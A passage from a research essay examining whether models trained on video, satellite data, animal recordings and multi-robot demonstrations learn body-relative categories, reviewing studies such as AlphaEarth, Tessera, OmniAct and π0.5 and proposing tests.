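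In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a model on varied everyday video, in which no single body was common to all the films. The codes mostly came to describe changes at particular places relative to the camera. Such a code might group a hand reaching into the upper left of the picture with a bird landing there, a grouping that would not be an affordance for a human body or any other. Even so, after the researchers trained a small network to translate known actions into codes, the model planned about as well as models trained with actions from the start. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) addresses the dependence on the camera by training on several views at once, so that one movement gets similar codes from each.

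### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A latent action code describes what someone did, but an agent also needs to know what would happen if it did something else, and it often can't learn this from watching alone. If D and E always rise and fall together, D may cause E, or a third variable may cause both. An agent can tell which by changing D and checking whether E changes too. A recording can contain such a test if the person in it carried one out.

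Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether a network could learn from such recordings how to experiment for itself. Each recording involved five variables with a new pattern of causes. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then made the best move to raise a chosen variable. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions. In every recording, variable D had no effect on variable E, even through other variables.

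The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was on the most influential route to E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to get nearly the best possible results. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched any of four shortcuts, such as repeating whichever earlier move had given the highest value. It also succeeded with ten variables of which only five mattered, testing the right five even in combinations that were not in its training. But it had to experiment during the test, because observation alone was not enough.

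Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. They gave it four written examples of experiments that tested whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In the examples, the answer was always one of the same two properties, and in the test it was the third. Chinchilla solved the new problem only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Text about science and debugging contains many interventions with explanations, so a model trained passively on text also learns from records of interventions.

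This separates intervening from learning how to intervene, which Pezzulo and colleagues combine. The network had to intervene to discover a new cause, as they would expect, but it had learned how to do so by watching an expert. Watching was enough because the recordings showed experiments together with their results, and because the network could later take the same actions as the expert. A drone that watches people open doors also sees actions and their results, but it can't take the same actions. The systems were also small and had no feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active learning to give more robust results in general.

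### Block towers with and without trial and error

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of learning in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The pictures came from a physics simulator and showed towers of two to four coloured blocks. In one task, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In the others, a misplaced block sat on top of the tower or on the floor beside it, and the model gave one or two numbers to move it to a better position.

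One version of the model learned by trial and error. It produced 16 answers for each picture, each answer received a reward, and training made the better answers more likely. For a move that left a stable tower, the reward was 20e^(−d²), where d was the distance from the best position. The other version learned from examples of correct answers. Both were trained for 10,000 steps. The researchers expected the trial-and-error version to transfer better to new tasks.

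Both versions did very well on the tasks they were trained on. The version that learned from examples judged stability correctly 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the version that learned by trial and error. Neither transferred reliably to other tasks. When models trained to move a block from the top of a tower had to move one from the floor, both versions scored slightly below zero out of a possible 20. Models trained to move a block both sideways and upwards should have been able to move it sideways alone. The version trained on examples scored 19.3 on this, but the trial-and-error version scored 5.4, partly because the latter often gave two numbers when the task asked for one. On photographs of real wooden towers, the versions trained to judge stability were right 59% and 60% of the time, below the human average.

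Probes could already read a tower's stability from the model's activity before either kind of training. The researchers suspect that a few pixels along the middle of the picture were enough to reveal it. The information was present, but the model did not use it well on new tasks.

This counts against the idea that trial and error automatically leads to better physical understanding, but it barely tests Pezzulo and colleagues' claim. The model gave an answer and received a score but was never shown whether the tower stood or fell, so its action had no sensory consequence. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried to correct this by showing the model two earlier moves and their results before it chose the last one, but what it learned did not transfer to the single-picture task. They acknowledge that longer sequences of actions might bring out an advantage.

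The two versions also received different amounts of information in training, since correct answers carry more information than scores. Held and Hein avoided this problem by giving both kittens nearly the same view. The equivalent here would be to record every attempt the trial-and-error model makes, along with its result, and train a second model on the recording.

Earlier training helped in some follow-up tests. An older model that had learned to move the top block then needed only a few examples to judge stability well, and it learned faster than a model without that training. It had gained something transferable that didn't show up in the immediate test, much as the carried kittens caught up within two days. In another test, a model that learned a second skill by trial and error kept its first, whereas training on examples of one task and then the other damaged the first skill.

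### Whose actions the film contained

V-JEPA 2-AC gives a rough measure, for one robot arm, of how much action data is needed to turn a regularity learned by watching into an affordance. Its 62 hours of robot video come to about 890,000 frames at the four frames per second used in training. That is less than one hour of robot video for every 16,000 hours of other video. This was enough for reaching and usually enough for picking up a cup, but not for grasping a box reliably.

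The goal picture corresponds to the intent in Khetarpal and colleagues' definition of an affordance. A cup affords lifting to the arm if some sequence of the arm's movements leads to a result close enough to the picture of the lifted cup. The frozen encoder can't capture how this depends on the arm, because it gives the same list of numbers for a cup whichever robot is about to reach for it. If the system has a boundary between what the arm can and can't lift that would shift with a wider gripper, that boundary must be in the predictor trained on the robot data.

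The arm also resembles the human bodies in the videos. It has two fingers that work at a table on objects made for human hands, and the people who operated it chose what to try. Training on tutorials favors an encoder that represents rims and handles. A robot with a suction cup depends on different properties. It can lift a sheet of glass by the middle of its smooth face but can't grip a sponge, while people in tutorials pick up both by the edges. If the encoder has discarded the difference between airtight and porous surfaces, a predictor that works only from the encoder's output can't recover it, however much robot data it is trained on.

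Researchers could test this by measuring how many hours each effector needs to reach the same success rate with the encoder trained on film and with one trained from scratch on the robot data. If training on film saved many hours for the gripper but few for the suction cup, its benefit would depend on how closely the robot's actions resembled those of the people filmed.

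## Models trained on satellite, radar and animal recordings

V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from video of people, whose hands are more like a robot's gripper than a suction cup. Satellite recordings contain far fewer traces of human action. A satellite's orbit doesn't depend on what is below it, and its instruments can include ones, such as radar, that don't correspond to any human sense. If passive training can produce categories that don't depend on human bodies, models of the Earth's surface are a good place to look for them.

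### Four models of the Earth's surface

AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model, summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land as an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use instead of the original images. The model takes input from three sources (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, *AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025). The Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites measure reflected sunlight in visible and infrared bands, and Landsat also measures heat. Sentinel-1 sends out radar pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud.

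During training, the model also had to reconstruct data that it did not receive as input. These data included longer-wavelength radar, laser measurements of vegetation height, ground elevation, monthly climate records, and variations in gravity that reveal how much water the land is storing.

The training penalty has four terms:

R + 0.05U + 0.02C + 0.001T.

R is the average error in reconstructing one randomly chosen image or measurement from each source. U is high when the embeddings of unrelated places line up, so lowering U spreads those embeddings out. C is the disagreement between two embeddings of the same place, one computed from all the inputs and the other after the program has dropped some. T is high when an embedding does not match a text about the same place. The last weight is tiny, but the terms have different natural scales, so the weights alone don't show how much each term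 influenced the result.

Each embedding consists of 64 numbers stored in 64 bytes. Brown and colleagues tested the embeddings on 15 tasks, including mapping crops, land use, tree genera and oil-palm plantations, detecting changes in land cover, and estimating how much water the land loses to the air. With at most a few hundred labelled examples per class, the embeddings produced errors that averaged about 24% lower than those of the next-best method.

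In *TerraMind*, Jakubik, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided images and maps into patches 160 m across and replaced each patch with a code from a fixed list of about 16,000. They trained the model to predict hidden codes from the visible ones. The penalty is −log p, as in language models, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct code. Random guessing would give a penalty of about 9.7 per patch. The sources include radar, optical images, elevation, land-use maps and written captions, so TerraMind can, for example, generate a radar image from an optical one.

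The Prithvi models use coarser images. According to *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (2025), the second version was trained on 4.2 million time series at a resolution of 30 metres. *Prithvi-EO-2.0* (2024) reports tests on disaster response, land cover and crop mapping, and ecosystem monitoring.

A fourth model, Tessera, involves the least human guidance. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) explain in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that it computes an embedding of 128 numbers for each 10-metre square from a year of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 measurements, without using the neighbouring squares. Training computes two embeddings from two random subsets of the cloud-free dates, then makes them more similar and reduces duplication among the 128 numbers. The procedure they describe uses no labels or text.

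### What the theories predict

A satellite's next position doesn't depend on what its instruments have just recorded, and a model trained on the recordings can't request another image. The selection claim therefore implies that the model has no action-relative categories of its own. Its groupings should depend on the statistics of the recordings, how much ground each measurement covers and how often the satellites pass over the same place.

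The data are too coarse to show most of the affordances discussed so far. An opening 0.6 m wide in a garden wall 0.3 m thick covers 0.18 square metres, less than 0.2% of a 10-metre square. Narrowing it until nobody could get through would hardly change the measurement. Elevation data on a 30-metre grid can show that a hillside is steep, which matters to anything that walks or drives, but not whether it has steps too high for a person to walk up.

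Sentinel-2 images a place on the equator every five days, so it may miss a flood that drains in two. Each of AlphaEarth's published embeddings covers a whole year, so a pond that freezes hard enough to hold up a cow for a month gets only one list of numbers. But that list may still contain information about the ice, because the model was trained to reconstruct images from particular dates.

A sensor can also produce a grouping that only looks like an affordance. Calm water and smooth tarmac both reflect a slanting radar pulse away from the satellite, so a still pond and a runway both appear dark. A model trained only on radar might group them together for that reason, whereas a water bug would group them because both support its weight. When wind roughens the water, the pond appears brighter and the model would no longer group it with the runway, even if the bug could still stand on the water.

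The sensorimotor theory applies to AlphaEarth better than one might expect, because the model's training data include some record of how the sensors moved. The small networks that reconstruct each source receive the embedding, the date and, for radar, details such as the satellite's heading. In the law S = g(P, E), P is the configuration of the sensor and E is the surroundings. The small networks learn something like g, which leaves the embedding to describe E. Brown and colleagues intended to separate the effects of measurement from what all the sources share in this way.

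Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz found that a record of movements could be enough for a network to learn spatial structure. But their simulated sensors could move in any direction, whereas a satellite repeats the same few passes at a great height, so its recordings can't show how a place's appearance changes as one walks up to it. Any sensorimotor laws AlphaEarth does learn should mostly end up in the small networks rather than in the embedding, where researchers look for categories.

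### How human purposes enter

People choose the sensors and the quantities computed from them. TerraMind, for example, learned to predict a vegetation index as a source in its own right. The formula is

(N − R) / (N + R),

where N is the reflected near-infrared light and R the reflected red light. Leaves reflect far more near-infrared than red, so a crop with N = 0.5 and R = 0.1 scores 0.67, while bare soil with N = 0.3 and R = 0.25 scores 0.09. Including the index gives the model an extra reason to separate green land from bare land, a distinction that matters to farmers.

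People also choose which places go into the training data. Brown and colleagues began with sites for which they had text. These sites cluster where people live and make up nearly a quarter of the 5.1 million in the training set. To offset this clustering, they spread most of the other sites over 846 ecological regions, but they kept only 500 sites on rock and ice and removed the open sea.

Labels and text carry human categories more directly. AlphaEarth was trained to reconstruct a 16-class land-cover map of the United States and to match its embeddings to Wikipedia articles and species records. TerraMind was trained on land-use maps, which show what people do with land, and on captions written by a vision-language model.

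Evaluation tasks influence which design a model's developers release, although they don't change the model's weights. AlphaEarth scored best when its training targets included every group of sources, among them the land-cover map and the text. Most of the tasks involved maps of crops, trees or land use, and a distinction that helped with none of the tasks would not have raised the score.

Even Tessera's data contain traces of human purposes, such as fields and roads. Farmers who use tractors tend not to cultivate slopes too steep for a tractor, so a model could learn to separate farmed from unfarmed land at the steepest slope a tractor can work. The model would then have learned an action-relative boundary from the landscape, without any text.

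### What probes and sparse autoencoders have found

*Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes could reconstruct 14 of 26 environmental variables from AlphaEarth's embeddings with an R² above 0.90, meaning that the reconstructions accounted for over 90% of the variation in each. For temperature and elevation, R² was close to 0.97.

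The embeddings also contain information about what people do. In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026) used them to classify farmland in Morocco as drip-irrigated, flood-irrigated, sprinkler-irrigated or rain-fed. The accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the best set of conventional satellite measurements.

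Familiar categories of land take up little of the embedding. Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, ran more than 130,000 classification experiments. Depending on the type of land cover, 2 to 12 of the embedding's 64 numbers were enough to reach 98% of the performance of all 64. Many of the other numbers may repeat the same information, so they don't necessarily hold 50 unfamiliar concepts. *NeurEO* (2026), a small study of locations in the United Kingdom, found that the embeddings there varied in fewer than ten effective dimensions. Removing the components most closely related to land cover and elevation revealed further geographical patterns that the larger variation had hidden, much as the lighting outweighed the sill in the doorway example.

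A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits an embedding into separate features. It rewrites the embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set and, unlike a probe, needs no labels. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, used one with 1,024 directions on Tessera's embeddings and then looked for features that matched known events.

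After California's Dixie Fire of 2021, 32 features became active on the burned land. Removing these features from the embeddings reduced the accuracy of a probe for burned land by 19 percentage points, while removing 32 random features had almost no effect. Another feature marked corn in Iowa. When farmers switched a field from corn to soy, the share of its pixels on which the feature was active fell from 82% to 5%, so the feature tracked the crop rather than the location.

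The features recorded how severe a disturbance was but usually not its cause. Logging, storms and bark beetles all remove the forest canopy abruptly, and Tessera represented them with largely the same features. A walker might need to tell them apart, since loggers usually take the trunks away and a storm leaves them lying across the path. One would expect this overlap in a model that groups places by how they look from above. The researchers did not test what anyone could do in those places.

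Tessera and AlphaEarth learned largely from the same satellites but retained different information. After small fires in the southeastern United States, the difference between burned and unburned land in Tessera rose to 1.56 times its earlier maximum, compared with 1.09 times in AlphaEarth. AlphaEarth separated corn from soy more than twice as strongly as Tessera did. Young and Keshav suggest that Tessera's training favors events within a year, while AlphaEarth's favors lasting conditions. They acknowledge that comparing two models can establish only a correlation. AlphaEarth also used text, land-cover labels and neighboring pixels, any of which might have contributed to the differences.

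*Annual Earth-observation embeddings encode wildfire disturbance and support simplified burned area mapping* (2026) found a similar difference in how the two models group pixels. In Tessera, burned and unburned pixels overlapped before a fire and separated in the year of the fire, when burning became one of the main differences between embeddings. In AlphaEarth, land cover type remained more prominent. Even without an agent, then, grouping depends on the training method as well as the sensor.

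These studies compared embeddings with physical measurements and with maps of crops, land cover and disturbances. None tested whether a model groups places by what a particular body could do there. A more direct test would compare the embeddings of places that a tractor can cross but a walker can't with those of places where the reverse is true, matched for vegetation and climate.

### Features that match no human label

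Benson and colleagues compared the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on AlphaEarth with 20 groups of concepts taken from published maps, such as water and cropland. Of the 672 features that had any usable signal, 80% matched none of the groups. At first sight, the model seems to have many concepts that people lack.

A control experiment makes the lack of matches much less surprising. The researchers trained another autoencoder with random, fixed directions, so it could not have learned any concepts as directions. About 76% of its usable features also matched nothing. The learned directions did capture real structure, since they left only 2.7% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained, compared with 22% for the random ones. But the lack of matches is weak evidence that this structure is foreign to people.

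The cause is mostly arithmetic. The matching score is the probability that a feature is more active at a random place inside a category than at one outside it, with ties counting as half. If a feature is active on a fraction p of the category and nowhere else, the score is

p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2.

The threshold for a match was 0.65, which requires p to be at least 0.3. Each pixel used about 16 of the 1,024 features, so the average feature was active on only 1.6% of pixels. Suppose cropland covers 20% of the land, and a feature with this average activity is active only on cropland. It would cover 8% of the cropland and score 0.54, which is too low to count as a match.

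Some unmatched features may therefore be subdivisions of familiar categories. Benson and colleagues picked out three features active mainly on trees and shrubs. One was concentrated in tropical rainforest climates, another in dry regions and the third in cold northern ones. But randomly dividing forests into compact regions of the same size matched climate maps about as well, so the features may represent geographic regions rather than types of vegetation.

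In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) studied location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. They found features for the Amazon rainforest and the Australian desert, and others that were active across varied landscapes around the world with no obvious theme. A few corresponded to faults in Sentinel-2 images around Greenland. These are clearly foreign to human categories, but in an uninteresting way, because they group places by a defect in the images.

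When a feature has no apparent theme, an unusual sensor may not be the cause. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that general-purpose vision models were harder for people to interpret than models of the same size trained with labels. The general-purpose models' features tended to spread over larger and less focused regions of a picture. Before attributing a model's strange features to radar, researchers would first have to show that they are stranger than those of a model trained in the same way on ordinary photographs.

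### Recordings of animals

Recordings of animals capture the actions of creatures whose bodies differ from ours. Suppose a small monkey gives one call and hides in the bushes when it sees an eagle, but gives another call and climbs a tree when it sees a leopard. The calls group predators by how an animal of that size can escape them. A species too heavy for an eagle to carry off would not need the eagle call.

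A model trained to predict the next sound would do better if it distinguished the two calls, because rustling undergrowth follows one and creaking branches follow the other. It could learn a category that depends on a monkey's body without having a body itself, just as language models can learn human categories from text.

Bats link action and perception even more closely, since they call to sense their surroundings by the echoes. The bat's motor command M produces the call, and the returning echo is its sensory input S. A microphone on the ground records the calls clearly but hardly any of the echoes that reach the bat's ears. Its recording therefore contains M with almost no S, the reverse of an ordinary film. A model might learn from it that calls come faster as the bat closes in on an insect, but not how the insect's echoes sounded to the bat.

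*NatureLM-audio* (2024) introduced a model that answers written questions about animal sounds. The model learned from recordings paired with text and can identify some species it was not trained on. According to *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), it combines an audio network with a language model that has 8 billion weights, and version 1.1 adds newer recordings and accepts longer ones.

NatureLM-audio is a poor test of whether models inherit categories from animals, because it is trained on text as well as sound. People label the recordings by species, context and behaviour, and the training data also include human speech and music. If the model separated eagle calls from leopard calls, it might have learned to do so from biologists' descriptions. A model trained only to predict animal sounds would be a better test, provided that researchers did not choose its recordings by type of call.

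Probes of bioacoustic models have so far provided more evidence about the sounds than about the callers' actions. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 88 acoustic measurements designed for speech from several models' embeddings of sounds from six groups of animals. Loudness was the easiest to recover, with an R² of 0.76, and pitch was the hardest, at 0.33. Larger animals generally make deeper sounds, so a model with poor information about pitch could lack one clue to the caller's size. However, the probes did not test for body size or for what the callers were doing.

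Speech models are a useful comparison because recordings of people can't transmit a monkey's categories. *Neural Representations, Natural Connections* (2026) describes earlier work by Sarkar and Magimai-Doss, who found that networks trained on human speech contain information about which animal is calling. They later found that training on animal sounds only marginally improved performance on several tasks. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has inherited anything from the animals' actions. It isn't strong evidence against inheritance either, since recognising a caller's voice doesn't require knowing what its body can do.

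### Unfamiliar sensors and unfamiliar actions

A category can seem strange to people because of the sensor, as when radar groups a still pond with a runway, or because of the actions behind the data. People can hear both monkey calls but may not see why one covers eagles and the other leopards until they consider how a small monkey escapes each predator. An unfamiliar sensor can still produce a familiar category. Tessera's corn feature, for example, comes from infrared and radar as well as visible light.

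Researchers could test whether the sensor causes the grouping by training the same model on data from different instruments, covering the same places and dates. Small ripples register as smooth at longer radar wavelengths, so the model should still group a slightly windswept pond with the runway. The wavelength would make no difference if the grouping depended on a water bug's weight.

Testing whether actions shape a model's categories requires keeping the sensor the same and varying the bodies. Suppose that farmers in one region use tractors on slopes of up to 15 degrees, while farmers in another work by hand on slopes of up to 30. Models trained separately on the two regions might place the boundary between farmed and unfarmed hillsides at 15 and 30 degrees, respectively. Real regions also differ in climate, soil and crops, so simulated farms on identical terrain would allow a cleaner comparison.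 For animal sounds, researchers could use the same microphones to record two species of different sizes that face the same predators.

| What changes while everything else stays fixed | Sensor-based boundary | Action-based boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Radar wavelength | moves | stays |
| Farm machinery or callers' bodies | stays | moves |
| Random starting weights | stays | stays |

If a boundary moves when only the starting weights change, it is probably an accident of training. This test must also keep the training method fixed, because Tessera and AlphaEarth differ despite being trained on data from mostly the same satellites. Young and Keshav propose the complementary experiment of training several models on the same Sentinel data with different objectives.

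Researchers could also try to teach an unfamiliar category to people, as others have done with concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. A map that shows radar echoes as colours might be enough for people to sort ponds and runways as the model does. People could learn the 15-degree boundary for hillsides from examples, but to predict where it would move for a new machine, they would need to know what slopes that machine can climb.

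## Agents trained to act through other bodies

Tractors and alarm calls can influence a passively trained model only through the traces they leave in its recordings. A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's next movements, and the recordings it learns from include robot movements. Engineers now train single policies on recordings from many different robots, so one set of weights has to control arms that differ in what they can reach and hold. This makes these policies a good place to look for categories that change with the body.

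Most of these policies still learn passively, because they imitate movements that a human operator or a planning program chose. They begin to act only after training.

### A common format for different arms

In 2023, Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration between many robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from different robots and trained shared policies on them. Robots differ in their cameras, joints and grippers, but a network has a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so engineers need a format that fits every robot.

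One option is to describe each movement by what the gripper does. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 numbers for a robot with two arms on a moving base. For each arm, six numbers give the change in the gripper's position and orientation, and one gives how far it is open. The last two describe the movement of the base. The same command to move the gripper 5 cm to the left can then work for an arm with six joints or one with seven, because each robot's own controller calculates how to turn the joints. But the format hides important differences between arms, since one may be able to reach behind a jug while another's elbow would hit it.

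Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, gave the network a description of the arm as well, with 12 slots for joints and parts of the gripper. An arm that needs nine slots leaves the first three empty, so the gripper always comes last. The network receives each joint's setting as a distance from the middle of its range, in radians for joints that turn and in tenths of a metre for joints that slide. For example, if a joint turns between 0 and 90 degrees and is at 60, its setting is 15 degrees past the middle, or 0.26 radians. The description also gives each joint's position and direction of movement relative to each camera, so the network can relate the arm to the objects in the picture. The outputs use the same slots, and training ignores the empty ones.

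### What more bodies add

To get enough bodies, Fan and colleagues had a program design arms at random. About 84% of the designs collided with themselves, and 97.5% of the rest could not reach suitable positions for grasping objects, so only about four in a thousand passed. The final collection held roughly a million successful recordings from 800,000 simulated arms, most with a reach of between 0.9 and 1.7 m. The arms picked up and placed objects, and opened and closed things. These bodies vary a good deal, but they are all single arms with grippers that can do household tasks, so the collection leaves out the bodies most likely to need unfamiliar categories.

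The policy succeeded in 63% of 2,000 simulated trials with arms and rooms that were not in its training data. Its success rate fell to 56.5% when the researchers trained it on half the arms, and to about 36% when they trained it on an eighth of them. However, each arm appears in only one or two recordings, so removing arms also removed data.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) separates the effect of training on more bodies from the effect of collecting more data for robots that walk. Within a class of similar robots, going from 5% of the training bodies to all of them could double the total reward. Collecting more recordings from only 5% of the bodies did not effectively replace training on more bodies. A policy trained on 817 simulated bodies also controlled a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid without further training.

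The description of the arm helped OmniAct most when the arm was unusual. In simulation, a comparison policy trained on the same recordings without the description reached 57.9%, about five points below OmniAct. On a real arm called OpenYAM, which had a shorter reach than almost any arm in training, OmniAct moved an object to its target in 13 of 20 trials, while the comparison policy failed in all 20. Pictures of an ordinary arm may provide most of the information a policy needs about it, since similar arms appear throughout the training data.

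Fan and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model, control some of the unfamiliar simulated arms. Astra succeeded in 41% of trials, compared with OmniAct's 65% on the same kinds of task, though Astra was tested on far fewer trials. With twice as many steps, Astra reached 55%, partly because it kept trying different solutions. General knowledge and repeated attempts can therefore make up for some lack of practice with a particular arm.

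### A human hand as one more robot

Kareer and colleagues treated recordings of people as data from another kind of robot. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while doing household tasks, and software tracked 17 points on each hand. The positions of the palm, middle finger and ring finger stood in for the gripper's position and orientation, and the movement of the head camera stood in for the movement of the robot's base. The researchers then continued training an existing policy, π0.5, on equal shares of human and robot recordings. The human recordings came to 14 hours and, for each task, included something that the robot recordings lacked.

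| Task | Shown only by people | Score with robot data | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | a new home | 32 | 71 |
| Tidy a dresser | a new home | 25 | 50 |
| Clear a table | new objects | 53 | 63 |
| Put eggs in cartons | sorting by colour | 57 | 78 |

The scores for the first two tasks are the percentage of successful attempts. The table score reflects how many objects the robot put in the right place, and the egg score is the percentage of eggs sorted correctly.

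These gains depended on the policy's training before it received the human recordings. Policies with no earlier robot training, or with only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks, gained nothing. The gains were largest when the earlier training also included robots of other designs. On the table-clearing task, recordings from a different robot arm helped about as much as human recordings, but neither helped as much as recordings from the robot that would do the task.

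In each of these tasks, people showed the robot something that both bodies could do. A gripper can sort brown and white eggs into separate cartons as well as a hand can, once the policy has learned the rule. The researchers did not estimate how far a person's hand was open, because this is hard to measure while the hand is holding something, so the policy learned to open and close its gripper only from robot data. How wide the gripper opens determines which objects it can grasp, as it did for V-JEPA 2-AC and the box. The human recordings could therefore teach the policy little about the limits on what a human hand can hold.

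### Whether the bodies share categories

Kareer and colleagues also plotted the policy's internal activity using t-SNE, a method that shows long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, keeping close neighbours together where possible. In the policy without earlier robot training, the points for human and robot recordings lay in separate regions. As the earlier training became more varied, the regions overlapped more and the benefit from human data grew. The researchers conclude that varied training produces representations that don't depend on the body.

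The maps support a weaker conclusion, that the body contributes less to the overall pattern of activity. t-SNE distorts larger distances, and a probe might still distinguish a hand from a gripper where the points overlap. The maps also compare only bodies, so they do not show whether the policy's activity is grouped by task or by object once the difference between bodies has shrunk. To find out, researchers could record the policy's activity while several bodies do the same tasks with the same objects, then measure how much body, task and object each contribute to the distances.

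Even a completely shared representation could support different categories for different bodies. In the room with the four openings, suppose one layer of a network records the height of each sill and another part records the highest step the current body can manage. The sill at opening B is 0.5 m high. The person's limit is about 0.7 m and the wheeled robot's is zero, so subtracting the sill height from the limit gives about 0.2 m for the person and −0.5 m for the robot. The first layer represents the opening identically for both bodies, and the boundary between passable and blocked appears only after the subtraction. A researcher who looked only at the first layer would find the shared representation and miss the body-specific categories.

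Kareer and colleagues' maps have this limitation because they show the last layer of the part of the policy that processes pictures and language. A smaller network then produces the movements, and differences between bodies could matter mainly in that network.

OmniAct's behaviour suggests that a single network can adapt to the body it controls. When an object was near the limit of the short Lite6 arm's reach, the policy approached from the side, with the gripper tilted only about 20 degrees from the table. With the OpenYAM arm, which could easily reach the same distance, the policy brought the gripper down from above. The area where an arm can grasp an object from above therefore seems to grow with the arm's reach, as an action-relative category should. But Fan and colleagues describe individual grasps without reporting how often each kind occurred, and they did not check whether the network's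 activity changes at the boundary between the two kinds of grasp.

Other robot policies seem to respond to objects in ways less suited to action. According to *AffordVLA* (Kong, Su and colleagues, 2026), current policies spread their attention over whole objects and even the background. Attention here means how strongly each part of the picture affects the policy's calculation. A policy may recognise a skillet but grasp it by the pan instead of the handle. Kong and colleagues attribute this to earlier training on pictures and text, which rewards a network for recognising an object's overall appearance.

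Their remedy uses a second system during training. Given an instruction such as "hammer the nail with the hammer", this system names a relevant part, like the handle, and finds it in the picture. Training then makes the policy's visual activity more like the second system's. The resulting policy beat the previous best by 20.5% in the easier version of a simulated test and by 12.8% in the harder one. But the second system receives only the picture and the instruction, not a description of the gripper. Handles are designed for human hands, and a robot with a magnet might do better to lift the hammer by its head. This kind of training can therefore bring a policy closer to human affordances without making it sensitive to those of the robot it controls.

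A robot can learn some of its limits through trial and error. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini plan tasks for a robot arm that a separate policy controlled. After each attempt, a model compared pictures from before and after each step, judged whether the step had worked and suggested reasons for any failure. These notes became part of the input for the next plan. Success rates rose over five attempts without any change to either model's weights.

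The notes sort instructions by what this arm can do with this policy. If the policy never learned to pick up bowls, that task will be listed as a likely failure even if the arm is strong enough. A better policy would change the list, as would a stronger arm, so researchers studying the effect of the body have to account for the controller's skill.

### Instructions learned only through movement

Robot policies usually start from models trained on human pictures and text, so any human categories in them may come from that training data. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, avoided this for language by training a network that learned words only by controlling a simulated agent, although part of its visual system had been trained on photographs.

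The agent acted in BabyAI, a world of small rooms divided into squares and containing coloured balls, boxes and keys. It could turn left or right, go forward, pick something up, drop it or open a door. Each of its 108 instructions combined one of six phrases, such as "go to" or "escape from", with one of six colours and one of three objects. The agent's network learned from 10,000 demonstrations by a program that could already follow the instructions. The network turned each instruction into a list of 128 numbers, and training adjusted those numbers only to help it choose the same actions as the program. The trained agent succeeded in about 85% of attempts to approach or pick up an object and up to 95% of attempts to move away from one.

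Milano and Nolfi then gave the same instructions to language and vision-language models. In each model, they found the 15 instructions whose lists of numbers were most similar to each instruction's own, and calculated the share of these neighbours that two models had in common. The agent's network shared about 0.70 of its neighbours with the language models Llama and DeepSeek, 0.68 with Qwen, and 0.66 with BLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. These values come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract gives 0.70 to 0.73 and its discussion 0.49 to 0.67. BERT and CLIP scored only 0.35 and 0.31, and random lists scored 0.13. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek shared between 0.83 and 0.93 of their neighbours with one another.

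The agreement looks less detailed when fewer neighbours are counted. If two models sorted the instructions into the same groups of 18 but ordered them at random within each group, each instruction would have 17 others in its group, and the expected fraction of its k nearest neighbours shared by both models would be k/17.

| Neighbours compared | Agent's network and Llama | Same groups of 18, random order within them | Random lists |
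|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The scores for Llama rise almost in proportion to the number of neighbours, as they would if the two networks agreed on groups of roughly 20 instructions but on little within each group. These could be groups of instructions that begin with the same phrase or that mention the same colour, since both kinds have 18 members. Agreement on the phrase groups would mean that both networks sort instructions partly by action, but agreement on the colour groups would provide little evidence about affordances. Listing the shared neighbours would show which kind of group the networks agree on.

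The result also depends on the measure. When Milano and Nolfi rotated one set of lists to fit another as closely as possible, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek again matched the agent's network best. BLIP fitted poorly, although it had shared nearly as many neighbours with the agent's network as those three models had.

Milano and Nolfi present their study as comparing passive observation with learning by interaction. But the agent's network was trained to imitate another program's recorded actions, so it too was passively trained. The study shows that training on records of action and training on ordinary text can lead to partly similar groupings. Much of that similarity may have come from the instructions, which were human sentences that already used categories such as balls and boxes, and approaching, picking up and avoiding. The researchers acknowledge the small vocabulary and very simple world,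 and caution that a similar arrangement doesn't establish a similar understanding. A network controlling an agent that could only push objects might arrange the same sentences differently.

### Unfamiliar concepts from familiar moves

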